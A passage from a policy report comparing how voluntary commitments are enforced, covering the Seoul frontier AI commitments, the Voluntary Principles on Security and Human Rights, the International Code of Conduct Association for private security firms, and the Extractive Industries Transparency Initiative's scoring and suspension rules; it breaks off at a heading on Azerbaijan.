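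Researchers have begun to get better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR stated whether redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, which a reader of a company's own report can rarely know. The pilot was closer to an inspection than any score based on public documents. But the four companies volunteered and can decline next time, and the pilot did not test whether they were keeping the Seoul commitments.

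The British and South Korean governments could fill part of the gap at little expense. Once a year, they could ask each of the twenty signatories for a link to its current framework, the changes since the last version and the reasons for them, and the safety report date and names of outside testers for each frontier model it released. They could then publish the answers and list the questions each company left unanswered. Companies might answer selectively, but the UK AI Security Institute already has its own record of which models it received and when.

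## Reporting to fellow members: the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights

Oil and mining companies in the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights report every year to the governments, human rights groups and other companies in the scheme, and sometimes have to present their work and answer questions. By contrast, no government sends a yearly list of questions to the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The other members of the Voluntary Principles know the industry well, but they do not inspect sites as part of the procedure, and outsiders never hear most of what they discuss.

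### Origins and content

In the 1990s critics accused several companies of sharing responsibility for abuses by the soldiers and police who protected their operations. Nigerian security forces crushed protests against Shell in Ogoniland. In 1998 Nigerian troops, flown in on helicopters leased by Chevron, shot dead two protesters at an offshore platform. A US jury later cleared Chevron of liability. Human rights groups also criticised BP for paying the Colombian army to guard its oilfields despite the army's record of abuses. The American and British governments, a group of companies and several NGOs agreed on the Principles in December 2000.

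The Voluntary Principles have three parts. Under the first, on risk assessment, a company should consider the danger its security arrangements pose to local people as well as threats to itself. It should look at the past conduct of the forces guarding it, whether local courts punish abuses, and what might happen to any equipment it gives those forces.

The second part covers soldiers and police, whom the company does not command. It should try to keep people credibly implicated in abuses away from its sites, encourage the forces to use only necessary and proportionate force, and report allegations to the authorities. The third part covers private guards. Companies have more power here because they choose the contractor and can dismiss it. (A separate code applies to the security firms themselves.)

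### The accountability procedure

#### Admission

A company first joins as an "engaged" member, without a vote. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026), it pays half the usual fee and has two to five years to seek full membership. The Initiative's Board considers applications twice a year and consults the members.

Companies must implement the Principles "throughout their operations". The Initiative's *Categories of Membership* requires them, at a minimum, to have policies that match the Principles, consider human rights in every security risk assessment, and take practical measures wherever the risk is more than insignificant.

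A company can join with serious allegations against it. In March 2025 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and a member since 2003, voted against admitting the Austrian energy company OMV. PAX explained in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that OMV had belonged to an oil consortium in Sudan between 1997 and 2003, when government forces and allied militias committed war crimes to secure the consortium's operations. PAX put the death toll at 12,000. Former executives of Lundin, another company in the consortium, were on trial in Sweden for aiding war crimes, which they denied. PAX also complained that OMV had refused since 2010 to discuss the matter with it.

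OMV joined despite these allegations, which shows that membership does not guarantee good conduct. Other members may still have good reason to want to influence such a company.

#### The annual report

Full members must submit a report by 30 April each year. The Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Reporting Guidelines* (2026) ask companies to describe their policies, risk assessments, dealings with security forces and work in selected countries. Companies choose their own performance indicators, and the guidelines mostly leave it to them whether to report outcomes, such as what happened after an allegation of abuse. A report may therefore mention that a company trained its guards but not whether they hurt fewer people afterwards. The reports are "not intended to grade" one member against another.

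The Initiative's *VPSHR in Practice* (2025) counts 36 reports for 2024, from 26 companies, seven NGOs and three governments. Few governments reported, although the rules require them to do so too. The 2026 list includes nine governments as full members, but one of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, gained that status only in March 2026.

#### The presentation and questions

Each year the Initiative selects some members to give a 15-to-20-minute presentation. Two other members, at least one from a different pillar, receive the slides a week in advance and review the presentation. Other members can then ask questions, and the presenter has 14 days to answer any that remain.

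The Initiative's *Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026) puts engaged companies first in the order of presentations, followed by members that have had a serious human rights incident. But an incident gives a member priority only if that member or the steering committee asks for a presentation. An NGO worried about a shooting at a mine cannot force the company to present.

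In 2024, the Initiative changed the name of these sessions from "verification" to "implementation review". The new name is more accurate because the presenter has wide discretion over which sites and policies to discuss, and the procedure does not require anyone to check the account on site.

#### Complaints

For years only members could complain about other members, as FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, explained in *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*. The current procedure dates from December 2024. It gives members and the secretariat as examples of who may bring a problem to the Board, which leaves room for complaints from outside. The Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026) then works as follows:

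1. The Board decides whether the allegation is credible and significant enough to pursue.

2. If it is, the Board holds a "multistakeholder dialogue", in which it speaks to whichever members and other people it thinks appropriate.

3. If the Board wants to go further, it asks whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would justify ending the membership. There are five possible grounds: serious or sustained failure to implement the Principles, sustained neglect of duties such as reporting, deliberate provision of false information, refusal to engage over a breach, and serious harm to the Initiative's reputation.

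4. If none of the grounds applies, the Board investigates and may set a corrective plan with a deadline. A member that completes the plan closes the case. Failure counts as a new alleged breach, and the process starts again, though the Board may speed it up.

5. If one of the grounds does apply, the Board investigates and may recommend termination to the full membership, which votes on it. The Board can still choose a corrective plan instead.

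#### Loss of status

The 2024 governance rules of the Voluntary Principles Initiative also contain a slower procedure, suited to matters such as missed reports. A member normally has between six months and two years to correct the problem. If it fails, the other members can declare it inactive, which removes its vote and its place at meetings. After two years of inactivity without reasonable efforts to improve, they can expel it, and it may reapply twelve months later. On this timetable, a company that ignored every warning could remain a nominal member for about four years.

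### What outsiders can see

| Item | What members see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | The full version | A version the company agrees to release, possibly edited |
| Secretariat's yearly summary | A draft, which they must approve | The final text, without naming members |
| Presentation | A brief summary on request, and the slides if the presenter agrees | Nothing |
| Answers to remaining questions | The full answers | Nothing |
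| Complaint file | Only the Board and members involved in the case | Nothing, unless the law requires disclosure |
| Expulsion | The Board's recommendation and the vote | The member's name disappears from the website |

Two documents that the Board approved in December 2025 differ on when companies' annual reports are published. Under the Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026), a report is published unless the company marks it confidential. Under the reporting guidelines, it is published only if the company chooses. The first rule would probably make more reports public, because it would include those from companies that express no preference.

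By June 2026 the Initiative's *2025 Annual Reports* page had 18 reports, 14 of them from companies. More arrive during the year, so a missing report does not prove that a company failed to submit one.

The argument for confidentiality is that it makes people more candid, which is why the Initiative does not record presentations. A manager who admitted in public that soldiers had beaten a villager might give evidence to someone suing the company, anger the government that commands the soldiers, or endanger a witness. In private, the manager could ask other companies how they had handled a similar case. The UK Government, which chaired the Initiative in 2025, values the Initiative for this kind of mutual learning and joint problem-solving.

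The argument is reasonable but hard to test, since outsiders cannot compare what companies disclose in private with what they publish. Confidentiality is also incomplete, because members must still hand over documents when a valid legal process requires it. The initiative could keep the details of an incident confidential and still disclose that a member had failed to report or to complete a corrective plan.

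### Amnesty's departure and later reforms

Amnesty International helped to write the Principles, but it and other NGOs wanted stronger enforcement from early on. In Amnesty International's *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* (2006), seven groups said they were disappointed that members had not agreed on what participation required. They asked for investigative panels and a process for recommending remedies when members failed to comply. Members adopted participation criteria in 2007, but the arguments continued. In *On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections on the path* (2021), Freeman, one of the scheme's founders, described crisis and even paralysis between 2007 and 2009.

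Oxfam America left in April 2013. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said it was leaving because of the lack of meaningful progress on independent assurance after more than ten years of discussion. Amnesty gave notice of its withdrawal on 29 May. It wrote that the Initiative had failed to develop "robust accountability systems for member companies", and that it did not believe it could hold companies to account by remaining a member (Amnesty International, 2013). It continued to support the Principles themselves and planned to use them in its campaigns.

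The Initiative has since addressed some of these criticisms. It made presentations compulsory in 2019 and adopted the current complaints procedure in 2024. From January 2026, its company and NGO members must also offer a complaints process to people whose rights they may affect. A villager near a mine therefore has a better chance of being heard by the company, but still has no right to a decision from the Initiative.

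The Initiative is also moving its legal home from the Netherlands to the United States to reduce costs and replacing a contracted secretariat with permanent staff, according to its *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026). None of these reforms makes independent assurance a condition of membership, which was Oxfam's central demand. PAX, which stayed, wrote in its latest report that the Initiative was "not half as credible as it could be".

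### Writing the Principles into contracts

A contract can give the Principles legal force. Their text recommends including them in agreements with private guards, so that a company can dismiss a contractor that breaks them. Under the reporting guidelines, companies should also refer to the Principles in agreements with public forces when feasible. These agreements are harder to enforce because a company cannot easily replace a national army.

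The best-known example is the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan pipeline, which carries oil from Azerbaijan through Georgia to Turkey's Mediterranean coast. A consortium led by BP signed agreements with the three governments in 2000. Amnesty warned in 2003 that the agreements could discourage the governments from protecting human rights, because they might have to compensate the consortium if new rules raised its costs.

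In May 2003 the consortium and the governments issued a joint statement supporting the Voluntary Principles. The governments then signed a security protocol that referred to the principles. That September the consortium gave a legally binding undertaking not to use the 2000 agreements to prevent the governments from regulating human rights, safety and the environment in line with international standards. These steps linked a voluntary code to the legal arrangements for a particular project, although the people living along the pipeline were not parties to those arrangements.

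It did not solve the problem of finding out about abuses. In 2011, a British government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies found that the consortium had failed to respond adequately to reports of intimidation by local security forces in north-east Turkey. The reports had arrived outside the consortium's formal complaints channels. A clause on security conduct is more useful if the company must also record and investigate complaints from any source.

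### Membership and results at sites

In July 2026, the Initiative's *Who we are* page listed ten governments, 33 companies and 26 NGOs, including engaged members. Freeman counted ten governments, 32 companies and 14 NGOs in January 2021, so almost all the growth since then has been among NGOs. Many of the newer NGO members work in Africa or Latin America and may know more about particular sites than international campaign groups do.

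The Netherlands and Norway are missing from the 2026 list, which gives no dates or reasons for departures. The Netherlands joined in 2001, according to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament that also named Norway as a member. The United States remains on the list and has a seat on the Board, but PAX believes that it has abandoned the approach to global governance that the Principles represent.

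There is little evidence on whether the Principles reduce violence. *Mozambique and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (Vandome and Vines, 2021) describes how the country used them as a framework for relations between companies, security forces and communities, but does not establish that abuses fell as a result. A study of Brazil commissioned to support the Initiative's local working group found uneven implementation among companies, but it relied on interviews and did not compare implementation over time.

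The Initiative's activity figures are even less informative on this point. For instance, it reported that its working group in Ghana had trained 21 guards who protect rivers from illegal mining. To measure an effect, researchers would need counts of injuries, complaints and uses of force at the same sites before and after a company adopted the Principles, along with figures from similar sites elsewhere. The reporting guidelines do not require companies to publish such counts.

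### What other members notice, and why they rarely expel anyone

Fellow members are well placed to notice a missing report, a weak policy or a risk assessment that ignores a local conflict. A security manager from another mining company may recognise an implausible answer that a civil servant would accept. Members are much less likely to discover an incident that the reporting company has hidden or does not know about.

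In 2024 Politico reported that soldiers based at the entrance to the Mozambique gas site of TotalEnergies, a member of the Initiative, had detained, tortured and killed civilians in 2021. TotalEnergies said it had no knowledge of the alleged events. The public learned of the allegations from a journalist, not from the Initiative.

Even members who know about a breach have little to gain from expelling the company responsible. Another company may worry that it will be next, and a government may not want to condemn an important investor or an ally. NGOs lose a chance to influence a company once it leaves. Some also receive money from other members, which they must disclose to the steering committee but not to the public. Pursuing a complaint also takes staff time, and PAX, which has cut its workforce by two-thirds, can no longer give the Initiative much of it.

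Removal is even harder because a contested vote needs 75 per cent support in every pillar. The 2026 list has 29 companies, nine governments and 20 NGOs as full members. If all of them voted, eight companies or three governments could block an expulsion that every other member supported. The Initiative's latest activities report mentions no expulsions, but the complaints procedure is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether members behaved well, settled their problems privately or chose not to accuse one another.

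## Certification, field monitoring and complaints in private security

Members of the Voluntary Principles question one another about the guards they hire. The firms that supply those guards have a separate scheme with more outside checks. Auditors examine the firms' management, and a permanent staff in Geneva follows news about the firms, visits some sites and takes complaints from people guards have harmed.

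### One text for states and another for companies

In January 2006 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened governments to discuss private military and security companies, which were then guarding convoys, diplomats and bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The talks were still under way in September 2007, when guards from the American company Blackwater shot dead 17 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. A year later, 17 states, including Afghanistan, China, Iraq and the United States, agreed on the text that the ICRC published as *The Montreux Document* (2009).

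The first part of the Montreux Document restates duties that states already have, whether they hire a private security company, have one working on their territory or are its home country. For example, a state may not hire a company to command a prisoner-of-war camp, because humanitarian law reserves that job for an officer of the state. The second part lists good practices, such as criteria for choosing a company and terms to put in its contract. The preface says the document is "not a legally binding instrument" and should not be read as creating new obligations.

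This disclaimer protects states less than the same words would in a technology pledge. A state that ignores the first part may be breaking the law, because the duties it lists come from treaties and customary law that apply with or without the document.

Companies cannot join the Montreux Document, which has 59 participating states according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (*The Montreux Document*). Switzerland therefore sponsored a second text for the industry, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which 58 companies signed in Geneva on 9 November 2010. The code covers the use of force, detention, the vetting and training of guards, and the complaints procedures that companies must run.

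For almost three years, companies could sign the code free of charge, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. Then, on 20 September 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to oversee the code.

### How the association checks a company

ICoCA's *Articles of Association* give companies, governments and civil society groups four seats each on the twelve-member board. A decision normally needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. Three directors from any one group, including industry, can therefore block a sanction that the other nine support. Absences can also prevent a decision. According to the minutes published by ICoCA (2026), too few voting industry directors attended the April 2026 meeting for the board to formally adopt any resolutions.

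A company goes through the procedure in this order:

1. **Joining.** ICoCA's staff look into the applicant's record. It can then enter as an affiliate, a transitional member or a certified member. Affiliates accept the code and the monitoring, but under ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2024) they have no vote and do not need a certificate.

2. **Certification.** An outside body audits the company's management against a recognised standard. ICoCA's *Certification* lists three: ISO 18788 and PSC.1 for security companies in general, and ISO 28007 for armed guards on ships. ICoCA accepts certificates only from auditing bodies that it recognises, and adds its own assessment. Its certification lasts three years.

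3. **Self-assessment.** Members and affiliates must report on their own performance every year, and the staff send each of them comments. In 2021, 94 of the 98 companies did so, and the other four had already said that they were leaving, according to ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022).

4. **Monitoring.** Staff follow news reports in several languages and make site visits, some planned and some in response to complaints. ICoCA's *Monitoring* adds that more than forty civil society groups pass on what they see locally. The executive director can also order a field review when there are signs of trouble or a member asks for one, unless the board decides otherwise.

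5. **Correction.** The staff first try to settle a problem by talking to the company. If that fails and the board finds a breach of the code, it gives the company a deadline to put things right.

6. **Suspension and removal.** If the company does not take reasonable steps by the deadline, or acts in bad faith, the board "shall initiate suspension proceedings". It may also suspend or remove a company that has not paid its dues 60 days after a notice.

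That "shall" gives the board less freedom than its counterpart in the Voluntary Principles, which can respond to a failed corrective plan with another one. But the board still has to decide that a breach has occurred, and three reluctant directors can prevent that decision.

ICoCA's budget limits how much of this work its staff can do. ICoCA (2025) reported spending about CHF 2.0 million in 2024 against revenue of CHF 1.8 million, and its reserve fell by more than half, to CHF 236,000. By 2025 the companies it oversees worked in 106 countries and sea areas, so the staff could visit only a small share of the places where guards were on duty.

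Governments supplied 54 per cent of the International Code of Conduct Association's (ICoCA) revenue in 2024 and companies' dues 39 per cent, so the association does not depend mainly on the firms it monitors. But the American contribution fell by almost half that year, to CHF 108,000, and ICoCA did not name the United States among its funders for 2025.

### Who signed and who joined

By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the code, but only 135 became founding members of the association that month.

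| Date | Companies | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 58 | First signatories of the code |
| September 2013 | 708 | All signatories of the code |
| September 2013 | 135 | Founding members of the association |
| 2021 | 98 | Members and affiliates |
| Early 2024 | 140 | Companies that had joined |
| Early 2025 | 165 | Companies that had joined |
| October 2025 | 177 | 85 certified members, 22 transitional members, 70 affiliates |
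| April 2026 | 189 | Companies in all three categories |

Some signatories probably wanted the label without the oversight, since signing was free and looked good in a bid. The figures cannot show whether this was true of about four in five signatories or fewer, and several other things were happening at the same time.

The industry's biggest markets were shrinking. American troops left Iraq in 2011, and most foreign troops left Afghanistan by the end of 2014. Somali pirates, whose attacks had led many ships to hire armed guards, captured very few vessels after 2012. A company that had signed the code to win work in those places might have closed, merged or gone back to guarding shopping centres. Reasons for leaving varied. Of the four companies that skipped the 2021 self-assessment, one left because of events in Afghanistan, another had stopped being a security company, and a third soon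 applied to rejoin.

ICoCA's members approved the certification procedure only in 2015, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Until then, early members paid dues but had no certificate to show customers.

Cost matters too, though the dues are probably the smaller part of it. Annual dues totalled about CHF 650,000 in 2024, an average of roughly CHF 4,000 to 4,600 across the 140 to 165 companies paying them. Companies also have to pay for an outside audit, and a small firm may first have to write the policies and keep the records an auditor expects. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that some companies remain affiliates because they cannot obtain ISO certification or because no customer asks for it. ICoCA has also introduced a category for very small companies, according to its board minutes (ICoCA, 2025).

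The number of companies nearly doubled between 2021 and April 2026 while the oversight remained in place, which fits this explanation better than it fits simple unwillingness. Some of that growth is in the lighter affiliate category, which included 70 of the 177 companies in October 2025. The 85 certified members are therefore a better starting point for counting the firms that have accepted the full scheme.

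### Customers who require membership

When a director asked in April 2026 what was driving the growth, ICoCA's staff said it was largely the terms of tenders, particularly in Iraq and Somalia. They estimated that about 90 per cent of demand came from clients. A contract that only members can win is a clear example of a club good, and a company can calculate what that contract is worth.

Governments were among the early customers to make ICoCA membership a condition of security contracts. In 2013 the US State Department said it expected to require membership in the next round of contracts for protecting its diplomats. Swiss embassies and other missions may hire only ICoCA members in places Switzerland classes as complex environments, meaning those with serious unrest or weak government. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal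 Act* (2026) says the rule persuaded a number of companies to join. Swiss officials also make their own visits to check whether the guards have the training and equipment promised in the contract.

Private clients can also require ICoCA membership. All security companies working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project led by TotalEnergies, must belong to the association. In March 2026 ICoCA took a film crew to Uganda to record how this requirement was raising standards. The film was made with the client and one of its contractors, so it is weak evidence that standards rose, but a contractor that lost its membership could lose the work.

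Purchasing has gaps that a buyer can partly close:

- A tender that asks only for a link with ICoCA may let in an affiliate with no certificate. The buyer needs to specify the category.
- A certified company may pass the work to a smaller firm outside the scheme. ICoCA lists oversight of subcontractors among its priorities, and Swiss law forbids subcontracting on federal protection contracts without the client's written consent.
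- A client can become an ICoCA observer without promising to hire members. In April 2026 some directors were uneasy about one such application, and the staff suggested asking future applicants for firmer evidence, such as a reference to ICoCA in their procurement documents.

OMV became an observer in 2025. PAX had opposed its admission to the Voluntary Principles. ICoCA's executive director told the board that some companies in the Voluntary Principles did not yet meet the standards the association would expect, particularly in their supply chains. Those companies are among the customers the scheme relies on.

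#### Swiss law on security services abroad

Switzerland has made the code compulsory for some companies, whether or not the government buys their services. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013), in force since September 2015, applies to companies that provide these services from Switzerland or that control, from Switzerland, a firm that provides them. It exempts ordinary guarding and protection work in most of Europe. Companies covered by the act must sign the code and declare their planned activities to the government in advance. The government must ban all or part of an activity if the company does not comply with the code. Anyone who defies a ban can go to prison for up to a year.

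Switzerland's *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* attaches legal consequences to losing membership of ICoCA, a voluntary association. A company that leaves or is expelled must tell the government at once and explain why. If nothing rules out its return, it has six months to rejoin. If it does not, the government must ban some or all of its activities.

So far the government has seldom used these powers. Only 21 companies declared activities in 2025. They were mostly industrial firms supporting foreign armed forces, private intelligence agencies and a large aviation company, and none declared that it guarded property. The authority opened one review and banned nothing. It had banned nothing in 2024 either, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *2024 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2025). In 2025 prosecutors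 penalised one person for failing to declare an activity, and the authority filed criminal complaints in two other cases. The absence of bans could mean that companies obey the law, that the riskier ones have set up elsewhere, or that officials miss breaches.

### The field review at North Mara

In April 2024 UN human rights experts sent a letter alleging abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. They mentioned the mine's security contractor, which ICoCA had certified. That December ICoCA sent a team, which interviewed guards, mine managers, police, civil society groups and local people.

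The team found no credible evidence that the contractor had taken part in abuses or was breaking the code. This is better evidence than a certificate because the team went to the mine and spoke to people who had no reason to favour the company. But ICoCA looked only at private security, not at the police, whom campaigners accuse of most of the killings at North Mara. Its findings about the contractor therefore do not show whether people were still being shot at the mine.

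ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to the contractor and to Barrick, the mine's owner, and published a summary of about a page. In the summary, ICoCA was rather generous to Barrick, writing that the company's efforts seemed to be helping relations with local communities. Outsiders cannot check that judgement against the interviews behind it. ICoCA has agreed to go back and document what has changed.

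### Complaints and remedies for victims

Someone harmed by a guard can complain to ICoCA directly or through a representative. The complaint must describe the harm to that person and specific conduct that, if it occurred, would break the code. ICoCA staff then direct the person to a procedure, possibly the company's own, that might provide a remedy. The staff remain neutral and cannot act for the victim.

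If the victim objects that the company's procedure is unfair, inaccessible or unable to provide a remedy, ICoCA staff review the objection. The board can then suggest another procedure, offer confidential mediation or recommend that the company correct the problem by a deadline. A company that does not cooperate risks suspension or removal. The articles do not allow ICoCA to "impose a specific award", so it cannot order a company to pay a victim.

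Before the association existed, War on Want, the Campaign Against Arms Trade and several Iraqi and Italian groups argued in their *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association* (2013) that the code would be credible only with a third-party complaints mechanism that could "truly ensure remedy". The articles adopted that September provide for a third party, but it can only press a company to offer a remedy.

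For 2025, ICoCA reported nine complaints against security companies, seven active compliance concerns and no terminations of membership. It turned away nine more complaints because they concerned other kinds of organisation. Nine complaints is a small number for 177 companies, many of them in countries such as Iraq, Somalia and South Sudan. The guards may have behaved well, but local people may also not have heard of ICoCA's office in Geneva or may be afraid of the company. ICoCA did not publish the outcomes of the nine complaints against security companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any victim received an apology or compensation.

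ICoCA acknowledges in its 2025 report that courts have convicted very few companies of complicity in abuses by private security providers, and that most victims are left without justice or an appropriate remedy. Its main response is the Corporate Accountability Initiative, which it launched in August 2025 with EU funding, alongside the legal group TRIAL International and partners in six countries. The project trains local groups to document abuses and supports court cases. This approach makes sense because courts can award compensation and ICoCA cannot. ICoCA also promised to publish more about its monitoring and complaints, and anonymised outcomes for each complaint would be an easy place to start.

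### Companies outside the scheme and the UN talks

ICoCA certification depends on customers demanding it, so it has little influence over companies whose customers don't. Russia's Wagner Group, for example, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries for governments that did not require certification.

Technology companies that provide security services are another group outside ICoCA's monitoring. The association wants to be able to monitor them and is considering revising the code. Its *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025) gives guidance to security providers, technology companies and their clients. Graduate students who worked with the association on drones proposed that the code also cover technology companies that test military equipment in conflict zones. Any change to the code would need the support of two-thirds of voting members in each of the three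 groups, so the existing security companies would have to agree.

States have meanwhile been discussing a separate instrument at the United Nations. *Open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2010), a Human Rights Council resolution sponsored by South Africa and many other states, set up a group to consider whether an international framework was possible. The United States and Britain, home to many of the largest companies, voted against the resolution. The Council created the current group in September 2017 to work out what a framework should contain.

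The group's mandate is to draft the content of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Progress report on the second session of the open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2021). The result could be a treaty or another non-binding text, so delegates can negotiate what companies and states should do without first settling the main disagreement, which is whether the framework will bind them.

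The group held formal sessions in April 2024 and April 2025, and informal meetings each December. On 27 April 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed it again. The title of his speech, reposted in Isenberg's *High Commissioner Türk* (2026), was still a call for "an effective international framework", more than fifteen years after the first group began looking into one.

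## Independent scoring and suspension: the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

ICoCA publishes little about how individual security companies perform. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) gives each member country a score out of 100, publishes its reasons and suspends countries that perform too poorly. Companies also take part, but the scores and suspensions apply only to countries.

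### What countries and companies publish

Oil, gas and mining can bring a government enormous sums, and citizens often cannot find out how much. Under EITI, companies disclose what they pay to government agencies, and an independent reviewer reconciles those payments with the government's receipts, according to UK EITI's *EITI Standard explainer* (2024). If a mining company reports paying $100 million and the treasury reports receiving $92 million, the public can see the gap and ask whether it is a bookkeeping difference or theft.

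EITI's rules, known as the Standard, now also cover licences, contracts, production, exports, state-owned companies and the ultimate owners of private companies. In each country, a group of government, company and civil society representatives oversees the work. EITI's *2025 Progress Report* counts 55 member countries, whose reports have covered a total of $3.3 trillion in revenue.

### How a country gets its score

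The current procedure comes from the part of the Standard that EITI (2025) revised in May 2025.

1. The national group collects evidence on each requirement and sends it to EITI's secretariat in Oslo. The secretariat also asks the public for views on how well government, companies and civil society take part. The country has to prove its case.

2. A validation team from the secretariat grades each requirement and proposes corrective actions where it finds gaps. It works mostly from documents and remote interviews, and visits the country only in exceptional cases.

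3. The national group has four weeks to comment and send further evidence.

4. A committee of EITI's board reviews the result and makes a recommendation. The board, which has a chair and 20 representatives of countries, companies and civil society groups, then decides by consensus, and EITI publishes the documents.

5. The board sets corrective actions and a date for the next validation. The secretariat checks the worst-graded requirements about halfway through that period.

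The scoring is independent of the country but not of EITI, since other staff at the same secretariat help countries prepare. The board's committee sometimes overrules the staff. In 2020 it lowered the grade staff had given Honduras for civil society engagement. The comment stage is a weaker safeguard, because staff give priority to comments agreed by the whole national group. A campaign group that disagrees with its government may struggle to get its view into those comments, although under the rules staff should allow for this.

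#### The formula

The Standard has three components: stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact. Each requirement earns a fixed number of points, and a component's score is the average for the requirements that apply to the country. The overall score is:

(engagement + transparency + outcomes) ÷ 3 + extra points

The board can award up to three extra points for the effectiveness and sustainability of a country's work, such as using the data to fight corruption.

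| Grade | Points for one requirement | Overall score | Next validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 100 | 91 or more | After 4–5 years |
| Very good | 90 | 80–90 | After 4–5 years |
| Good | 70, or 80 if improving | 65–79 | After 3–4 years |
| Limited | 50, or 60 if improving | 50–64 | After 2–4 years |
| Poor | 25, or 35 if improving | 25–49 | After 2–3 years, with suspension |
| Very poor | 0 | 0–24 | After 2–3 years, with suspension |

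Senegal scored 89 overall in March 2026, according to EITI's *Décision du Conseil d'administration de l'ITIE concernant le résultat de la Validation* (2026). It scored 87.5 for engagement, 81 for transparency and 92.5 for outcomes, an average of 87, and received two extra points. The board listed 11 corrective actions and set the next validation for October 2030.

This way of averaging gives some requirements much more weight than others. Senegal's transparency score covered 23 requirements, while the other two components had four each, so each requirement in those two counted almost six times as much as a transparency requirement. The country's worst grade, 50, was for transfers of mining revenue to local communities, which were still outstanding. Raising that grade to 90 would have added only about 0.6 points to the overall score, although people living beside a mine might consider those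 transfers the most important requirement.

Liberia earned a "very good" rating in July 2026 with exactly 80, the lowest score that qualifies. allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026) mentions an additional point, without which the country would have been rated "good" and been due for its next validation sooner. The bands also leave out fractions such as 79.5, although fractional scores do occur, as when the United Kingdom scored 87.5 in 2025. Anyone copying the system could close this gap by writing "80 or more, but less than 91".

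Comparing scores over time can mislead, because EITI has changed its grading model three times since 2006, according to its *Validation*. The United Kingdom's score fell from 90 under one model to 87.5 under the next, but this does not show that its disclosures got worse.

### Grounds for suspension and removal

#### Missed deadlines

EITI automatically suspends a country that publishes its data late. Figures for 2023, for example, were due by the end of 2025. The board lifts the suspension if the data appears within six months of the deadline. It is supposed to remove the country from EITI after a year of suspension.

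Suspension worked as the rules intend in Guyana but not in Ethiopia. The board suspended Guyana on 1 February 2023 for failing to publish its report for 2020, and lifted the suspension after the report came out on 30 June, according to Chabrol's *Global extractive industries transparency watchdog lifts Guyana's suspension* (2023). It suspended Ethiopia for a missed deadline in July 2022 and still had not removed the country three years later. According to EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025), the board put off Ethiopia's assessment because the national group had not met since 2022.

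A country can ask for more time only in advance and in exceptional circumstances. Nigeria requested an extra 12 months for its 2026 validation because budget problems had delayed hiring a firm to write its report. The board did not consider this exceptional and refused, according to Addeh (2026), *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request*.

#### Poor progress

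A country with an overall score below 50 is suspended until it improves. The board may also suspend a country whose scores do not rise between validations, and it removes countries that repeatedly make no progress. The board has some discretion and can consider factors such as political change or how close the country came to meeting a requirement.

#### Restricted civil society

The board must suspend a country graded "poor" or "very poor" for the engagement of government, companies or civil society, whatever its overall score. A country can therefore publish excellent data and still be suspended if its government prevents people from discussing it. For example, a country that scores 25 on civil society engagement and 90 on every other requirement would have an overall score of about 85, which is "very good", but the board would still have to suspend it.

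Mexico failed on both its score and its protection of civil society. EITI's *Mexico has achieved a low overall score* (2022) reports a score of 49.5 points and serious breaches of the rules protecting civil society. Cameroon scored 53 points in 2024, enough to avoid suspension for a low score, but the board suspended it on civil society grounds, according to EITI's *Le Cameroun obtient un score global assez faible* (2024).

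Cameroon was still suspended in October 2026, when its mining minister met EITI's chair in Brussels to ask for the suspension to end (Bangda 2026, *Cameroun : à Bruxelles, le ministre des Mines négocie la levée*). The ministry's *Cameroon Advocates for Lifting of Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) Suspension* said the country would request an early validation once it had a timetable for reforms. Two years of suspension had evidently concerned the government, but not enough for it to produce that timetable.

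#### Political instability

The board can suspend a country where conflict or upheaval makes the work impossible, and a government in that position can request suspension itself. The board suspended Myanmar after the military coup of February 2021, and the EITI removed the country three years later (EITI 2024). By then, Myanmar's national group no longer existed, and nobody had published independently verified data since the suspension.

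A coup does not always lead to suspension. Burkina Faso had two in 2022 but kept publishing reports, and the board praised its national group while expressing serious concerns, according to Mines Actu. The country has since left the initiative. Cameroun24's *Le Burkina Faso claque la porte de l'ITIE* reported that Burkina Faso had created its own mining oversight body, attached directly to the president.

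EITI's board removes, or "delists", a suspended country that misses the board's deadline for solving the problem or repeatedly fails to make progress. The country can ask the board to reconsider, appeal to a meeting of EITI's members, and reapply at any time. EITI's *Countries* lists eight former members, some of which withdrew before the board could remove them.

### Azerbaijan's suspension and withdrawal

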